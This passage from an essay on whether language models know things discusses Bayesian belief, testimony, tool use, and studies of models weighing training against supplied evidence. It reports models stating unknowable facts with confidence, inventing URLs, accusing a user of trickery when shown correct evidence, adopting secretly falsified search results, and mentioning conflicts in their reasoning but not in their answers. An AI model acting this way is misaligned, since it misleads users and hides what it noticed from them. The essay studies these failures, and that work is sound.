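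The hidden number is both an estimate and a degree of belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) explains that Bayesian epistemology measures degrees of belief as probabilities. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease is also making an estimate, so calling an output an estimate is no reason to deny that it expresses a belief. The models tested in the paper did not behave as good Bayesians, though. They were confident and accurate when given true evidence but responded inconsistently when the evidence conflicted.

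It isn't always clear which belief to attribute to a model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities after each round of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning came before, so two conversations with the same model can end in different beliefs. Wording can have a similar effect. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which four open models named a former holder of a position even though they could also produce the current one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt led the models to give the current name in 61–81% of these cases.

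### Recognising a name

Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism that affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku tries to answer a question. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. When they gave Claude the start of a sentence to continue, without the usual chat format, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

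A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the researchers asked about a familiar name, Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball".

To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin. Claude then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical", as if it were unsure. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and the researchers needed unusually strong interventions to get interesting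 effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can also misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, although more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Apparently, recognising Karpathy's name was enough to make Claude guess, even though it couldn't recall one of his papers. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

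In Sosa's terms, an answer that Claude gives because it recognises the name and recalls the fact can be apt. If Claude's guess had happened to be one of Karpathy's papers, it would have been accurate but not apt, like a poor shot that the wind carries to the target. The circuit is also evidence against the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes what it knows from what it is making up. But the circuit's signal responds only to whether a name is familiar. It gives no reason to think that a particular answer is true, so it falls well short of Hila's reflective knowledge.

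### Napoleon's birth year

Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance from knowledge by description. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), he tied acquaintance to sense-data, the immediate contents of experience. We know other things only through descriptions that fit them. Everyone alive today knows Napoleon by description, for example as the emperor who lost at Waterloo. It would be hard to show that a language model knows anything by acquaintance, because whether it has any experiences is an open question. On Russell's account, people also know most things only by description.

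A reader gets the date of Napoleon's birth, 1769, through testimony. Somebody recorded the date, historians copied it, and the reader trusted the book. A model trained on such books depends on the same chain, just as the continuation about the Moon landing depends on people having reported it. If second-hand information can give the reader knowledge, then being second-hand can't be what prevents a model's information from giving it knowledge.

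*Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a model trained on text acquires what testimony produces but not the standing of someone who testifies. In ordinary testimony, a speaker takes responsibility for a claim and a hearer decides whether to trust it. The paper predicts that models will preserve general patterns of a practice better than the identity of sources or the reasons for doubting them.

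A reader who learns that a history book is unreliable can doubt the dates they got from it. A model would struggle to do this because it usually can't tell which documents it learned a date from. People have some of the same difficulty, since most adults have forgotten where they learned Napoleon's birth year. Models also seem to learn more from sources that the rest of their training data confirms. This has some of the effect of trusting reliable witnesses, although training involves no decision to trust anyone.

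A speaker can sometimes pass on knowledge of something without believing it. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds teaches it accurately, and her pupils gain knowledge of it from her. If Lackey is right, people could gain knowledge from a reliable model even if it has no beliefs, as the sceptics claim.

The pupils would have more trouble if the teacher stated her guesses as firmly as her facts. DeVilling points out in *The Polite Liar* (2025) that good calibration doesn't prevent this. If a calibrated model words every answer as a plain fact, users can't tell which answers to doubt.

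### Answers that rest on a result obtained now

Working something out is a way to know it first-hand, just as observing it is, and models can work things out without any tools. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, it calculates the answer rather than repeating what someone else said it was.

Some facts, however, are not in the training data and can't be worked out from it. DeVilling gives the example of a commercial model he tested in October 2024. When asked for the time in Tokyo, it answered 3:47 in the afternoon, and it would have given the same answer if it had been two in the morning there. It said it couldn't know the time only after the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time information.

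If developers connect the model to a clock, the answer changes with the time. The software puts the clock's reading into the context, and the model gives a high probability to the tokens that repeat it. The model still computes a next-token distribution, and its phrasing still comes from training. But the time it reports comes from the clock and could not be estimated from human writing, which contains no information about the present time.

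Running code has a similar effect on calculations. When a model runs a short program to find a remainder and copies the result, its answer comes from a calculation made on the spot. Searching the web is less direct. A model that looks up Napoleon's birth year has first-hand access to the page's text but not to the birth, so it gets more testimony, as a person does from an encyclopedia.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that such additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". On an internalist account they may be right, because a model can copy a clock reading without considering whether the clock works. On a reliabilist account, a tool that makes answers more accurate can add to what the system knows. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that web search raised every tested model's overall accuracy on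 fast-changing facts. The best models' main weakness was reasoning about what they had found.

Lookup and memory can also mix within a single answer. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked which web pages models tried to read while answering financial questions. In 26.7% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5 tried a site that had not appeared in its search results, such as the US securities regulator's. These addresses failed more often than those found by searching, partly because the model had invented some of them. When one worked, the model got the figures from the page, but it knew to look there from its training.

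### When the evidence contradicts the training

An answer rests on supplied evidence only if different evidence would have changed it. Gemini 3 failed this test in November 2025, when Karpathy tried the model a day before its release. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that news articles, images and screenshots of search results did not change its answer, and that its replies included the accusation that Karpathy was trying to trick it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it corrected the date once it had access to real-time information.

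Earlier research had also found that models kept using what they learned in training. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which models tended to give their memorised answer instead of the different one in the passage they were given. A later study used real corrections instead of invented ones and found fewer failures, though a correction was more likely to fail if it mentioned the model's old answer. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models still drew on learned facts when told to rely only on the supplied text.

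Recent experiments more often find the opposite problem. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Across six kinds of fact, the models kept to the answer from training in only 24% of cases, partly because the smaller ones had never learned some of the facts. They did so in 58% of cases for countries' official languages, which most of the models knew well.

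Larger models generally relied more on their training, but wording also mattered a lot. For one model, replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and its equivalents for other countries changed the rate by 95 percentage points. A single figure for how often a model overrides its evidence would therefore be misleading.

A model that keeps "Warsaw" in this experiment is right to do so. To distinguish stubbornness from good judgement, researchers need to know whether the model's answer or the evidence is correct. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked small open models 542 factual questions, first without help and then with a tool's answer, which the researchers had set to be right or wrong.

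| Model | Kept its right answer when the tool was wrong | Followed the tool when only the tool was right | Repeated the tool's answer when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |

When these models were wrong and the tool was right, they overrode the tool at most 7–14% of the time, so their answers usually rested on the evidence supplied. But they followed wrong tools nearly as readily, which suggests that they generally deferred to tools and did little to assess either the tool's answer or their own. Training could weaken this habit without improving their judgement. One method raised the share of right answers that Mistral kept when the tool was wrong from 10.9% to 53.4%, but it also reduced how often the model followed a correct tool from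 86.0% to 57.9%.

Larger models defer less, though still often. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models search the web and secretly replaced the answers in the search results with plausible false ones. The models adopted the false answer on 56% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after seeing altered results. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted false answers on 33–40% of the questions they had got right alone. Even when the altered pages gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the original 14 models adopted it about 13% of the time. Telling the models to verify results reduced these errors and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right.

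Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, studied whether models tell the user about such a conflict. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, convincing documents that supported wrong answers to questions the models could reliably answer. On most of the question sets, the models usually followed the document. Only about a third of all responses pointed out the contradiction, and those responses were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answer would often not learn about it.
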